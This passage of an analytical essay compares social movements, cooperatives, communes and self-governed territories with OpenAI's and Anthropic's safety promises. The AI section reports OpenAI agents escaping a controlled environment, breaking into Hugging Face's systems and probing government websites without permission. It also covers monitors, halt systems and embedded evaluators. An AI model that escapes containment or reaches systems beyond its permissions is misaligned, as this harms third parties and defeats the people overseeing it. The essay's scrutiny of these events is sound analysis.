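Time was still a problem. If 300 people each speak for two minutes, a discussion lasts ten hours. People with jobs, children or long journeys home had less influence than those who could stay all night, much as Freeman had described 40 years earlier. New York's occupiers added a smaller council of delegates from working groups, but police cleared the park on 15 November, before the council had much chance to develop.

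Occupy London camped outside St Paul's Cathedral from October 2011 until February 2012. Homeless people soon joined the camp, which put its principles to a harder test. Juliane Reinecke, a management scholar who spent time there as an ethnographer, described how the activists responded in a 2018 article in Organization Studies. They opposed inequality and wanted the camp to be open to everybody, so they welcomed the newcomers and shared food and shelter with them. At first, living together weakened the usual boundary between activists and homeless people.

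Some homeless residents had addictions or serious mental health problems that volunteers could not treat, and many activists had homes to return to. Everyone had an equal right to speak, but not everyone was equally able to take part in long meetings. Activists later spent more and more of their time on care and security, and they again began to distinguish between occupiers and people who needed help. Reinecke's account suggests that a movement can sincerely practise equality and still reproduce the inequalities people bring with them. A camp with few resources could not correct years of poverty, so its difficulties do not show that equality is a bad method for a better-funded organisation.

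It is also hard to say whether Occupy succeeded. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, notes that researchers struggle to identify success when a movement's goals are vague or its members disagree. Occupy never adopted a single set of demands. It drew attention to inequality, and some participants went on to campaign against household debt, but it left no organisation that could negotiate with a government or run in elections.

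### From Spain's squares to government

Spain's 15M movement took its name from protests on 15 May 2011, four months before Occupy. Its camps used similar assemblies, but the movement had a much larger political legacy. After leaving Madrid's central square in June, participants set up neighbourhood assemblies and joined campaigns to stop banks evicting families.

In January 2014 academics and activists founded Podemos ("We can"), a party meant to turn the movement's support into votes. It won five seats in the European Parliament four months later. That autumn its members voted on two plans for organising the party. One had three leaders and would have filled some senior positions by lot. The other, from the party's best-known figure, Pablo Iglesias, had a single general secretary. Iglesias's more centralised plan won more than 80% of the vote.

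At first this seemed to work. Podemos and its allies won about 21% of the vote in the 2015 general election, and in 2020 the party entered government as the junior partner of the Socialists. But its founders fell out, and several left to form or join rival groups. In 2023 it won only five seats as part of Sumar, a broader left-wing alliance, and left the alliance that December. Power had quickly concentrated at the top, as Michels would have expected, but this did not prevent factions. Factional disputes and the strains of coalition government both contributed to the party's decline.

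Barcelona en Comú, a local platform that drew on 15M and the housing movement, won the 2015 city election. Its leader, Ada Colau, had been a spokesperson for the campaign against evictions. As mayor, she required developers to set aside 30% of many new housing projects for affordable homes. The city also launched Decidim, an open-source website where residents can propose and discuss policies. Decidim remained in use after Colau lost office in 2023, and other cities, including Helsinki and New York, have used it for participatory budgeting.

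Decidim is a durable result that partly preserves the self-government of the assemblies in the squares. Those assemblies made their own decisions, but on most matters the website passes residents' proposals to officials, who can reject them.

Differences in internal democracy cannot explain why 15M led to parties and Occupy did not, because the two movements made decisions in much the same way. Spain's electoral system gives new parties a better chance than America's does, and more than a fifth of Spain's workforce was unemployed in 2011.

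### What psychologists have measured

Studies of how participation affects people are more encouraging than the history of these organisations. *Emergent Prefigurative Politics and Social Psychological Processes*, by the psychologists David Clarke and John Drury (2024), is a review of research on groups that try to practise their goals in the present. They screened 337 articles and kept 19 studies, published between 2016 and 2023. Twelve were about community projects, such as shared gardens, and seven about social movements or other collective action.

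The most common finding was empowerment, meaning people felt more able to change things. Participants also described a new sense of identity, a stronger sense of community and, in some studies, better well-being. In a study of American Occupy camps, people contrasted the close relationships they found there with the isolation of their ordinary lives. Members of a feminist collective in Nicaragua became more involved in civic life.

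These findings support part of Polletta's argument about solidarity and skill. But the studies relied mainly on interviews and observation, and people who found a group exhausting may have left before a researcher arrived. The direction of causation is also unclear, because the same studies often treat empowerment as both a reason people adopt democratic methods and a result of using them.

None of the outcomes in the review measures whether campaigns won, or whether groups survived or achieved what they had promised. Clarke and Drury limited their search to psychology, so this gap partly reflects what psychologists choose to study. But people can feel more powerful without gaining any power. Someone could leave an assembly with more confidence and new friends even if the government ignored all of the assembly's demands.

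### Is prefiguration the opposite of strategy?

Yates (2021), in *Prefigurative Politics and Social Movement Strategy*, argues that a movement's strategy involves more than pressing opponents for concessions. A movement also has to keep itself going, bring people into action and coordinate what they do. Yates calls these tasks reproduction, mobilisation and coordination, and finds that prefigurative practices, such as practising equality, play a part in all three. Yates therefore rejects the common criticism that activists who concentrate on these practices neglect the work of winning.

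It makes little sense to ask whether activists were being principled or strategic when the same practice was both. Letting residents decide at SNCC's meetings treated them as equals, and it also recruited and trained the people the campaign needed. Occupy's kitchens put its values into practice and made it possible for people to stay in the camps.

This does not show that prefigurative methods are a good strategy, because the same method can help with one task and hinder another. Consensus helped SNCC mobilise people in Mississippi but gave its staff no way to choose between rival programmes, and Occupy's open assemblies were better at drawing crowds than at coordinating them. Movements can solve this without putting one person in charge if they keep open discussion in local groups, elect delegates to handle wider decisions, and replace delegates who ignore the members, as Freeman recommended.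 Gamson's data cannot show whether that combination works better than central command, because his study did not treat accountable delegation as a separate category.

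## Do institutions built on a movement's own principles last?

Social movements have left behind institutions meant to run on their principles every day, such as worker-owned firms, villages that hold property in common and city budgets that residents help write. Barcelona's Decidim website, another example, kept running after the mayor who launched it left office. Researchers can measure how long these institutions survive. But an institution can survive by giving up its principles, and it can keep them for decades without anyone copying it, so survival, adherence to principle and spread need separate evidence.

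### Worker cooperatives

In a worker cooperative, employees own most or all of the capital and each member has one vote. The definition in *What do we really know about worker co-operatives?* (Pérotin, 2016) also requires that every category of employee be able to join and that most employees be members.

Many economists expected worker cooperatives either to fail or to turn into ordinary companies. Garcia and McLachlan (2025), in *Worker cooperative 'regeneration'*, call this the degeneration thesis. In 1984 the economist Avner Ben-Ner described one way a cooperative could turn into an ordinary company. Suppose ten members each add $50,000 a year to their firm's income and share the total equally, while the going wage is $30,000. If one member retires and the others hire an employee as a replacement, nine people share $470,000 and each gets about $52,200. With five members and five employees,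 each member gets $70,000. The remaining members gain each time an employee replaces a member, until a few owners employ everybody else. The incentive disappears if sharing the profits makes members work so much better that an employee would add $20,000 less than a member in this example.

Pérotin's earlier review, *The Performance of Workers' Cooperatives*, cites clear evidence of this process in Israel and among early American cooperatives. Researchers found no sign of it in France, where cooperatives must share profits with non-members on the same terms as members, and members cannot sell their shares at a gain. French cooperatives also have an "asset lock", so if one closes, its remaining assets go to another cooperative or a charity.

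Such rules can have gaps. Cooperatives in Mondragon, a large group based in Spain's Basque Country, must keep at least 75% of their workers as members. But the group grew partly through conventional subsidiaries, and by about 2015 only 40% of its employees were members. These cases suggest that cooperatives keep their principles longer when the rules make abandoning those principles unprofitable, whatever the founders believed.

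The evidence does not support a second theory, which predicts that cooperatives will invest too little because a worker who retires in three years gains nothing from a machine that pays for itself in ten. In seven French industry groups, cooperatives' investment grew at least as fast as other firms'. Members may care more about keeping their jobs than about taking out profits.

#### How long cooperatives survive

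Some of the best evidence on survival comes from Uruguay. *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (Burdín 2013) followed 29,125 firms founded between 1997 and 2009, including 223 worker-managed ones. Over that period, 40% of the worker-managed firms closed, compared with 53% of the conventional ones.

Uruguayan cooperatives need at least six members, and very small firms close more often, so the raw comparison favours cooperatives. Burdín therefore excluded the smallest firms and adjusted for size, starting wages, industry, founding year and payroll tax. Worker-managed firms still had a 29% lower hazard of closing. If comparable conventional firms closed at a steady 10% a year, about 35 out of 100 would remain after ten years, compared with about 48 out of 100 worker-managed firms.

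The advantage came from services. Burdín found no significant difference in manufacturing or transport. The advantage was at least as large in the boom of 2004 to 2007 as in Uruguay's economic crisis of 1999 to 2002, which is evidence against the explanation that members keep failing firms open because they have nowhere else to work. Steadier employment statistically accounted for about a third of the advantage. Burdín could not measure productivity or rule out that unusually motivated people choose to join cooperatives.

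*Worker takeovers* (Dean, 2024) uses Uruguayan records up to 2013 to separate cooperatives that workers started from scratch from those they formed by taking over a failed company. Among all but the smallest firms, about 10% of conventional firms, 37% of new cooperatives and 60% of takeovers survived for ten years. The figure for takeovers is imprecise because there were few of them. Workers in takeovers earned roughly a fifth less than workers elsewhere, but about the same as other people who had lost jobs at failed companies and moved to young firms. A firm may therefore survive partly because its owners accept pay they would refuse if they had better options.

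In France, cooperatives and other firms both closed at an average rate of 11% a year between 1979 and 1998. Pérotin concludes that cooperatives survive at least as well as conventional firms, but notes that much of the evidence comes from countries whose rules prevent cooperatives from turning into conventional firms.

*Crafting alternative work organisations* traced two worker buyouts over ten years and found that the change in legal ownership did not automatically make the workplaces democratic. The survival studies do not measure workplace democracy.

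Cooperatives have spread much less than their survival rates would suggest. Pérotin counts at least 25,000 in Italy and 17,000 in Spain, but only about 2,600 in France and 500 to 600 in Britain. Both Pérotin and Burdín conclude that cooperatives are rare because people start too few, not because the cooperatives fail. Founders may struggle to raise capital, and many have never seen a cooperative at work.

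### Communes and costly commitments

Communes demand more of their members than cooperatives do, because members live together as well as work together. Sosis and Bressler tested whether demanding rules help communes last (*Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, 2003). According to the theory of costly signalling, giving up alcohol, private property or contact with outsiders shows that a member is committed, because someone who wanted only the material benefits would not make these sacrifices.

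In a study of 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, the religious communes lasted longer and imposed more than twice as many costly requirements. Religious communes with more requirements survived longer, but the number of requirements made no difference among secular ones.

This is a problem for the view that practising a principle strictly helps to preserve it. Secular communes whose members gave up property for the sake of equality were acting consistently, but this strictness did not make the communes last longer. One possible reason is that secular members expect a better life now and can see whether they are getting it, whereas religious members expect their main reward after death, so a disappointing life in the commune is not evidence to them that the project has failed.

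Religious communes may also last longer because they have other advantages. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) studied 454 modern American communes and found that 86% of the religious ones survived from 1995 to 2000, compared with 78% of the others. The difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for size, age, land ownership and other factors. The odds of survival were about 2.5 times as high for communes that owned their land. Doubling a commune's membership raised its odds by an estimated 39%.

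Joining fees, income sharing and shared meals did not significantly predict survival, which counts against the costly signalling theory for modern communes. But only 233 communes had complete enough data for this analysis. The estimate for religion was still positive, with odds of survival about 1.5 times as high, so the study does not rule out an effect. It also left out 96 communes that the researchers could not trace, many of which had probably closed.

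### Equality on the kibbutz

Israel's kibbutzim are a rare example of secular communities that kept strict equality for generations. The first was founded in 1910. Kibbutz members pooled their income and had similar living standards whatever work they did. Economic theory predicts that such equality will drive away the most skilled people, attract the least productive and tempt everyone to work less.

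In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), the economist Ran Abramitzky examined why this did not happen sooner. Kibbutzim screened applicants, and members who left could not take a share of the common property, so leaving a prosperous kibbutz meant giving up a lot. Shared ideals and social pressure also helped.

Kibbutzim borrowed heavily during the high inflation of the early 1980s. When the government brought inflation down in 1985, real interest rates rose and many could not repay their debts. Living standards fell and more members left, with skilled members especially likely to go. From the 1990s, many kibbutzim began to pay members according to their work. Abramitzky found that wealthier and more ideologically committed kibbutzim stayed more equal.

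Most kibbutzim survived, but by the early 2010s roughly three-quarters of the 270 or so had given up equal pay, their most distinctive principle, though they usually kept a safety net for poorer members. Conviction and money both slowed the change, which suggests that a community's ability to keep its principles depends partly on its wealth.

### Participatory budgeting in Brazil

In participatory budgeting, residents help decide how a government spends part of its money. Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil, began the practice in 1989 after the left-wing Workers' Party won the mayor's office. At open assemblies, residents ranked local needs, such as sewers and paved roads, and elected delegates to work out an investment plan. Under the rules, districts with worse services got more money. Attendance grew from around a thousand people at the start to well over ten thousand a year by the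 early 2000s.

The Workers' Party lost the 2004 city election. Its successors kept the assemblies but gave them less support, and the city fell behind on projects that residents had chosen. In 2017 a new mayor suspended the process, citing a lack of money. The city later revived the assemblies, but they had much less influence than in the 1990s. No law obliged mayors to follow the residents' decisions, so the institution depended on politicians who wanted it to work. French law, by contrast, protects cooperatives from members who might be tempted to undermine them.

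Participatory budgeting declined in Porto Alegre, but it may still have achieved a good deal. In *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (2014), Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler compared large Brazilian cities over about 20 years. Cities with participatory budgeting spent more on health care and had more civil society organisations and lower infant mortality. These associations were stronger where the programme had lasted longer.

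This is some of the best evidence that a democratic method can improve people's lives as well as their sense of power. But cities chose whether to adopt the programme, and those that kept it for many years may have had more capable governments in other ways. Long-running programmes could show stronger results because they improve with practice, or because cities tend to drop programmes that are going badly.

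Participatory budgeting has spread further than any other institution in this section, to more than 10,000 places worldwide by one count from around 2020. Ernesto Ganuza and Gianpaolo Baiocchi argued in a 2012 article that it spread so easily partly because governments copied the meetings without the reforms that had given those meetings power. In many places, residents decide how to spend a small fund while officials control the rest of the budget.

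### Two self-governed territories

The Zapatistas in southern Mexico and a Kurdish-led movement in north-east Syria both set up their own governments. Both took territory by armed force and then tried to run it through local assemblies, so neither fits the usual division between violent and prefigurative movements. Both also faced hostile states and armed groups.

#### The Zapatistas

The Zapatista Army of National Liberation, a mainly indigenous force, seized several towns in the state of Chiapas on 1 January 1994. The government declared a ceasefire after 12 days, under pressure from large protests. Törnberg (2021) points out in *Prefigurative politics and social change* that indigenous communities in the area had been developing their own forms of self-government for years before the uprising, so the rebels did not have to invent a system afterward. They set up autonomous municipalities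 with their own schools and clinics, and in 2003 added regional councils whose members rotated.

In November 2023 the Zapatistas announced that they had dissolved the municipalities and councils. In their statements they described growing violence between drug cartels in Chiapas and criticised their own structure as a pyramid whose authorities had grown distant from the villages. Each community now has its own local government, answerable to its assembly. Communities can form regional collectives to coordinate health, education and defence, but these depend on the communities' decisions.

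The restructuring was partly an attempt to reverse the concentration of power that Michels thought inevitable. The Zapatistas gave up institutions that had lasted two decades to stay closer to their principles, whereas most kibbutzim did the opposite. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the new system works because most information about it comes from the movement. The Zapatistas were still hosting international gatherings in Chiapas in August 2025.

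#### North-east Syria

In 2012, during the civil war, the Syrian army withdrew from most Kurdish towns and a Kurdish party took over. The party followed the ideas of Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned leader of a Kurdish armed movement in Turkey, who proposed a federation of local councils instead of a new state. A man and a woman jointly chaired each public body. Practice did not always match the principles. In 2014 Human Rights Watch documented arbitrary arrests of the party's opponents and the use of child soldiers.

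With American air support, the movement's forces drove back the Islamic State group and took control of about a quarter of Syria, including many Arab areas. Turkey, which saw these forces as an extension of its own Kurdish enemy, took the district of Afrin in 2018 and a strip of land along the border in 2019. Törnberg writes that the model collapsed in 2018 when Turkish and allied forces regained Kobani. This seems to confuse Kobani with Afrin, since Kobani remained under Kurdish-led control and the administration lasted for years afterwards.

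The Kurdish-led administration's position weakened after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, because the United States began to support the new government in Damascus. In January 2026 government forces took Raqqa and most of the other Arab areas within days, helped by local fighters who changed sides. Under an agreement on 30 January, the Kurdish-led forces and civil administration were to merge into the Syrian state. Some local practices could survive the merger, but the separate system of government would end.

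#### What outside force did

Mexico's government used soldiers to contain the Zapatistas, tolerated paramilitary groups, and offered welfare payments that drew some families away. After an offensive in 1995, it did not seriously try again to retake the whole territory, which had supporters abroad and limited military importance. North-east Syria had oil fields, dams and a long border with Turkey, so its neighbours had stronger reasons to fight for it. The region also depended more on a foreign ally than the Zapatistas did.

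Differences in internal democracy cannot explain why one territory lost its autonomy and the other still had it in 2025. Arab fighters' willingness to change sides suggests that the Syrian administration had won less loyalty outside Kurdish areas, but a national army's offensive would have threatened even a popular government.

### How small experiments might change a larger system

Törnberg uses research on new technologies to explain when a small political experiment can transform a society. New technologies often develop in protected niches, such as the military, before they can compete with established ones. In his account, a political experiment can follow five pathways, depending on how much pressure the existing order is under, how well developed the alternative is when that pressure comes, and how people in power respond.

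| Pathway | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The existing order is stable, and the experiment stays small | Christiania, a squatted district in Copenhagen |
| Adaptation | People in power suppress the experiment, borrow from it or absorb it | Germany's Green Party |
| De-alignment and realignment | The old order collapses before an alternative is ready, and rival groups compete to replace it | Egypt in 2011 |
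| Substitution | A well-developed alternative replaces an order under severe pressure | The Zapatistas |
| Reconfiguration | The system adopts a seemingly compatible practice that gradually changes it | Copyleft software licences |

Adaptation has the most evidence. Germany's Greens began as an "anti-party" that rotated its leaders to prevent a new elite from forming. They dropped rotation in 1987 and joined a national government in 1998. Participatory budgeting changed in a similar way in many of the places that copied it.

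The evidence for substitution is much weaker. Törnberg acknowledges that the Zapatistas achieved only a local transition and did not replace Mexico's political system. North-east Syria also fits the theory poorly. He places it in the third pathway, where no alternative is ready, yet calls its model "relatively well developed". The region's later defeat suggests that military protection can matter more than how well developed an alternative is.

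Reconfiguration is plausible but largely unproven. A copyleft licence lets anyone use and change a program, provided any version they distribute carries the same licence, so sharing can spread through ordinary copyright law. Copyleft software now runs much of the internet, but it has not replaced the system of private ownership that its founders opposed, and companies also use it to provide services whose own code they keep secret.

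Törnberg chose his cases to illustrate the pathways, so they cannot show how often each occurs. Researchers may also call an alternative "ready" only after seeing that it succeeded. To test the theory, they would have to rate how developed many experiments are before a crisis hits, then check whether the better-developed ones were more likely to replace what came before.

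## How do AI developers' stated aims compare with their methods?

Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote down their principles early on, so their later conduct can be checked against those principles, much as researchers have done for cooperatives and kibbutzim. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021.

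Both companies want AI to be safe and democratic, but these are separate aims. A company could build a safe system without consulting anyone, and voters could approve a dangerous one. "Democratic" can mean that everyone gets to use AI, that democratic countries have the most powerful systems, or that the public helps decide what companies build.

### What the companies say they want

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even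 chance that the project would succeed within two years.

The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. This is in tension with the promise to step aside, because a company that believes it must lead will be reluctant to conclude that a rival deserves its help. OpenAI also decides for itself which rivals qualify.

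The Charter promises widely shared benefits and opposes undue concentrations of power, but it does not offer the public a role in decisions. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in *Our principles* (2026), writing that key decisions about AI should follow democratic processes and egalitarian principles, and that AI labs should not make them alone.

Anthropic justifies building a technology it considers dangerous partly as necessary for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), the company argued that some safety problems appear only in large, capable models, so researchers need access to such models to study them.

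Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can influence its rivals, who copy its safety techniques and have to match its practices to attract talented staff. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits to a "real tension", because the leading company has the most influence and its lead also speeds up the whole field.

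Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly, limit its adversaries' access to advanced chips, and share AI's benefits with countries that support it. His proposal is about which governments should hold power, and it is compatible with a few executives making most of the important decisions inside the leading democracy.

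The argument is that several organisations can build powerful AI, so it will arrive even if the careful ones abstain, and how dangerous it is will depend on how its builders behave. A careful company that keeps its lead can do better research, set an example and advise governments with some authority, rather than leaving this work to others. On this view, competing is part of making AI safe. Whether or not the argument is sound, it implies that a careful company should sometimes use its lead to slow down.

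### Promises to stop

Anthropic's clearest statements on this point are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to the safeguards the company must have in place before it goes further. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times.

| Version | Anthropic's position on stopping alone |
|---|---|
| First, September 2023 | It would pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, except in an extreme emergency |
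| Second, October 2024 | It kept the requirement, but might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Third, February 2026 | It dropped the general promise to pause alone, and listed separately what it would do itself and what it thought the whole industry should do |

Anthropic explained the 2026 change by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. But Anthropic already had powerful rivals when it made the original promise in 2023. It may have had good reasons to change its mind, but the change makes its methods less strict than those it first announced.

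Under the February version, Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. An outsider could argue that both conditions were nearly met that autumn. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race, although he was mainly discussing its commercial success. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

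OpenAI has loosened its commitments too. In 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival has nearly disappeared. Its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise as one way the company's structure encouraged good behaviour, but Euronews (2026) reported that Altman's new principles left it out. The principles say instead that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The new wording does not specify what would trigger this cooperation or commit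 OpenAI to stop competing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company considers the old promise in force.

The American government has not encouraged either company to stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". The same week, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

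### Ownership and money

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing. It capped investors' returns, initially at 100 times their investment, and the original nonprofit stayed in control. OpenAI presented the cap as a safety measure in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, saying that unlimited returns might tempt the company to release something catastrophically dangerous.

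In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns. Its subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the subsidiary's board. An earlier plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI dropped it only after public opposition and negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI can reasonably point out that its Charter anticipated a need for "substantial resources", but it gave up what it had earlier described as a protection against reckless deployment.

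Critics have also pointed to the change in OpenAI's mission statement, though the loss of the profit cap matters more. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traced the change to the 2024 version, a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The change is weaker evidence than it looks because the new sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which also omitted "safely" and dealt with safety separately.

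Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Altman postponed OpenAI's sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

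Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Some early evidence supports this. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude publicly the next year, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

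### When the companies slowed down

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous AI agents escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company put its largest planned training run on hold. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. The company admitted to "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

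OpenAI paused training in September after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

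Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run. OpenAI has since introduced a version of this requirement.

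These pauses are good evidence that safety affects what OpenAI does, because they delayed its research and a product it could have sold. But both pauses came after its systems had caused incidents outside the company. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI also decided for itself how long to pause and what would count as safe enough to resume.

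Anthropic took a smaller step that did not depend on an incident it had caused. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei acknowledging that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses elsewhere in his essay. The delay is meant to prevent the fastest form of recursive self-improvement, in which each new model immediately starts to build the next one.

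Both companies would prefer to slow down together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman used a staff meeting in September to discuss a voluntary pause with rival labs. On the same day in November that Amodei announced the 14-day rule, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that it wanted labs to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Yet OpenAI treats competition as a democratic safeguard as well as a source of risk. *People must remain in control of the future*, the same OpenAI proposal, defends commercial competition as a way to prevent a concentration of power.

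On 5 December 2026, the rivals Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they withheld both their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. This was careful, and it gave up a chance to show off their models. But two companies decided which government to tell about a problem that affects people everywhere, although it is hard to see how they could have consulted the public without helping attackers.

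### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, whether or not other companies did so. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. In October, Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Under these agreements, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

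Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent if they earn a fraction of what the employees beside them earn and may later want to work for the company. In his view, the arrangement looks more like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

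Karpf's concern about enforcement is well founded. Six firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord in September that calls for outside evaluators, but it creates no new law, and President Trump described it as "morally binding". Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require the other leading developers to accept embedded evaluators, and in November he included this requirement in an outline for legislation. Even without legal force, evaluators who can publish their findings let outsiders check the companies' safety claims, though the public still has no say in what the companies build.

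### Asking the public

The companies have tried to involve the public more directly. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The organisers asked roughly 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the population in age, sex, income and region, what principles an AI system should follow. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

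Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept the remaining ones that had support across opinion groups, and rewrote them as principles. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

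Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on language and maths tests, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. But that model was a research model, not the Claude that customers used. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026 it replaced that constitution with a much longer one written by its own staff.

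OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme offered ten grants of $100,000 in 2023 for methods of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The ten winners tried methods such as video discussions, crowdsourced audits and maps of the values people shared. OpenAI said in advance that the results would not be binding. Some teams found that participants' views changed often and that people with poor internet access were hard to reach.

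In early 2024 OpenAI set up a team to build on this work, and in 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. It compared their judgements with its own rules for how models should behave, then adopted some of the changes they suggested and postponed or rejected others.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | Democratic Inputs to AI | OpenAI's 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
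| Who took part | About 1,000 Americans | Ten teams and their participants | More than 1,000 people worldwide |
| What they worked on | Principles for a model's behaviour | Ways of gathering public views | Preferred answers from a model |
| Who had the final say | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What came of it | A research model and one added principle | Published lessons and a new team | Some changes to the rules |

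These projects had a modest effect on how chatbots answer. None of them let participants decide whether or how quickly to train a more powerful model, or what level of risk to accept. Participants could only advise, as residents mostly do on Barcelona's Decidim website, but unlike those residents, they could not vote out the people who made the final decisions.

### The charge of acting without consent

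Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses both companies of promising democracy later while refusing it now. It quotes Altman in 2016 describing a plan to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. OpenAI never held such an election, and its board consists mostly of business executives. The article calls Altman's promise a lie, but the quotation alone cannot show whether he lied or abandoned a sincere plan.

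The article also argues that if the companies respected public opinion, they would stop trying to make AI more capable. It cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But people can be uneasy about a technology and still prefer regulating it to halting its development.

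A better argument for the charge is that AI development puts people at risk without their consent. Companies do not usually ask the public's permission to launch a product, because customers can decline to buy it. But AI companies' own leaders and researchers say a catastrophe is possible, and nobody could opt out of that.

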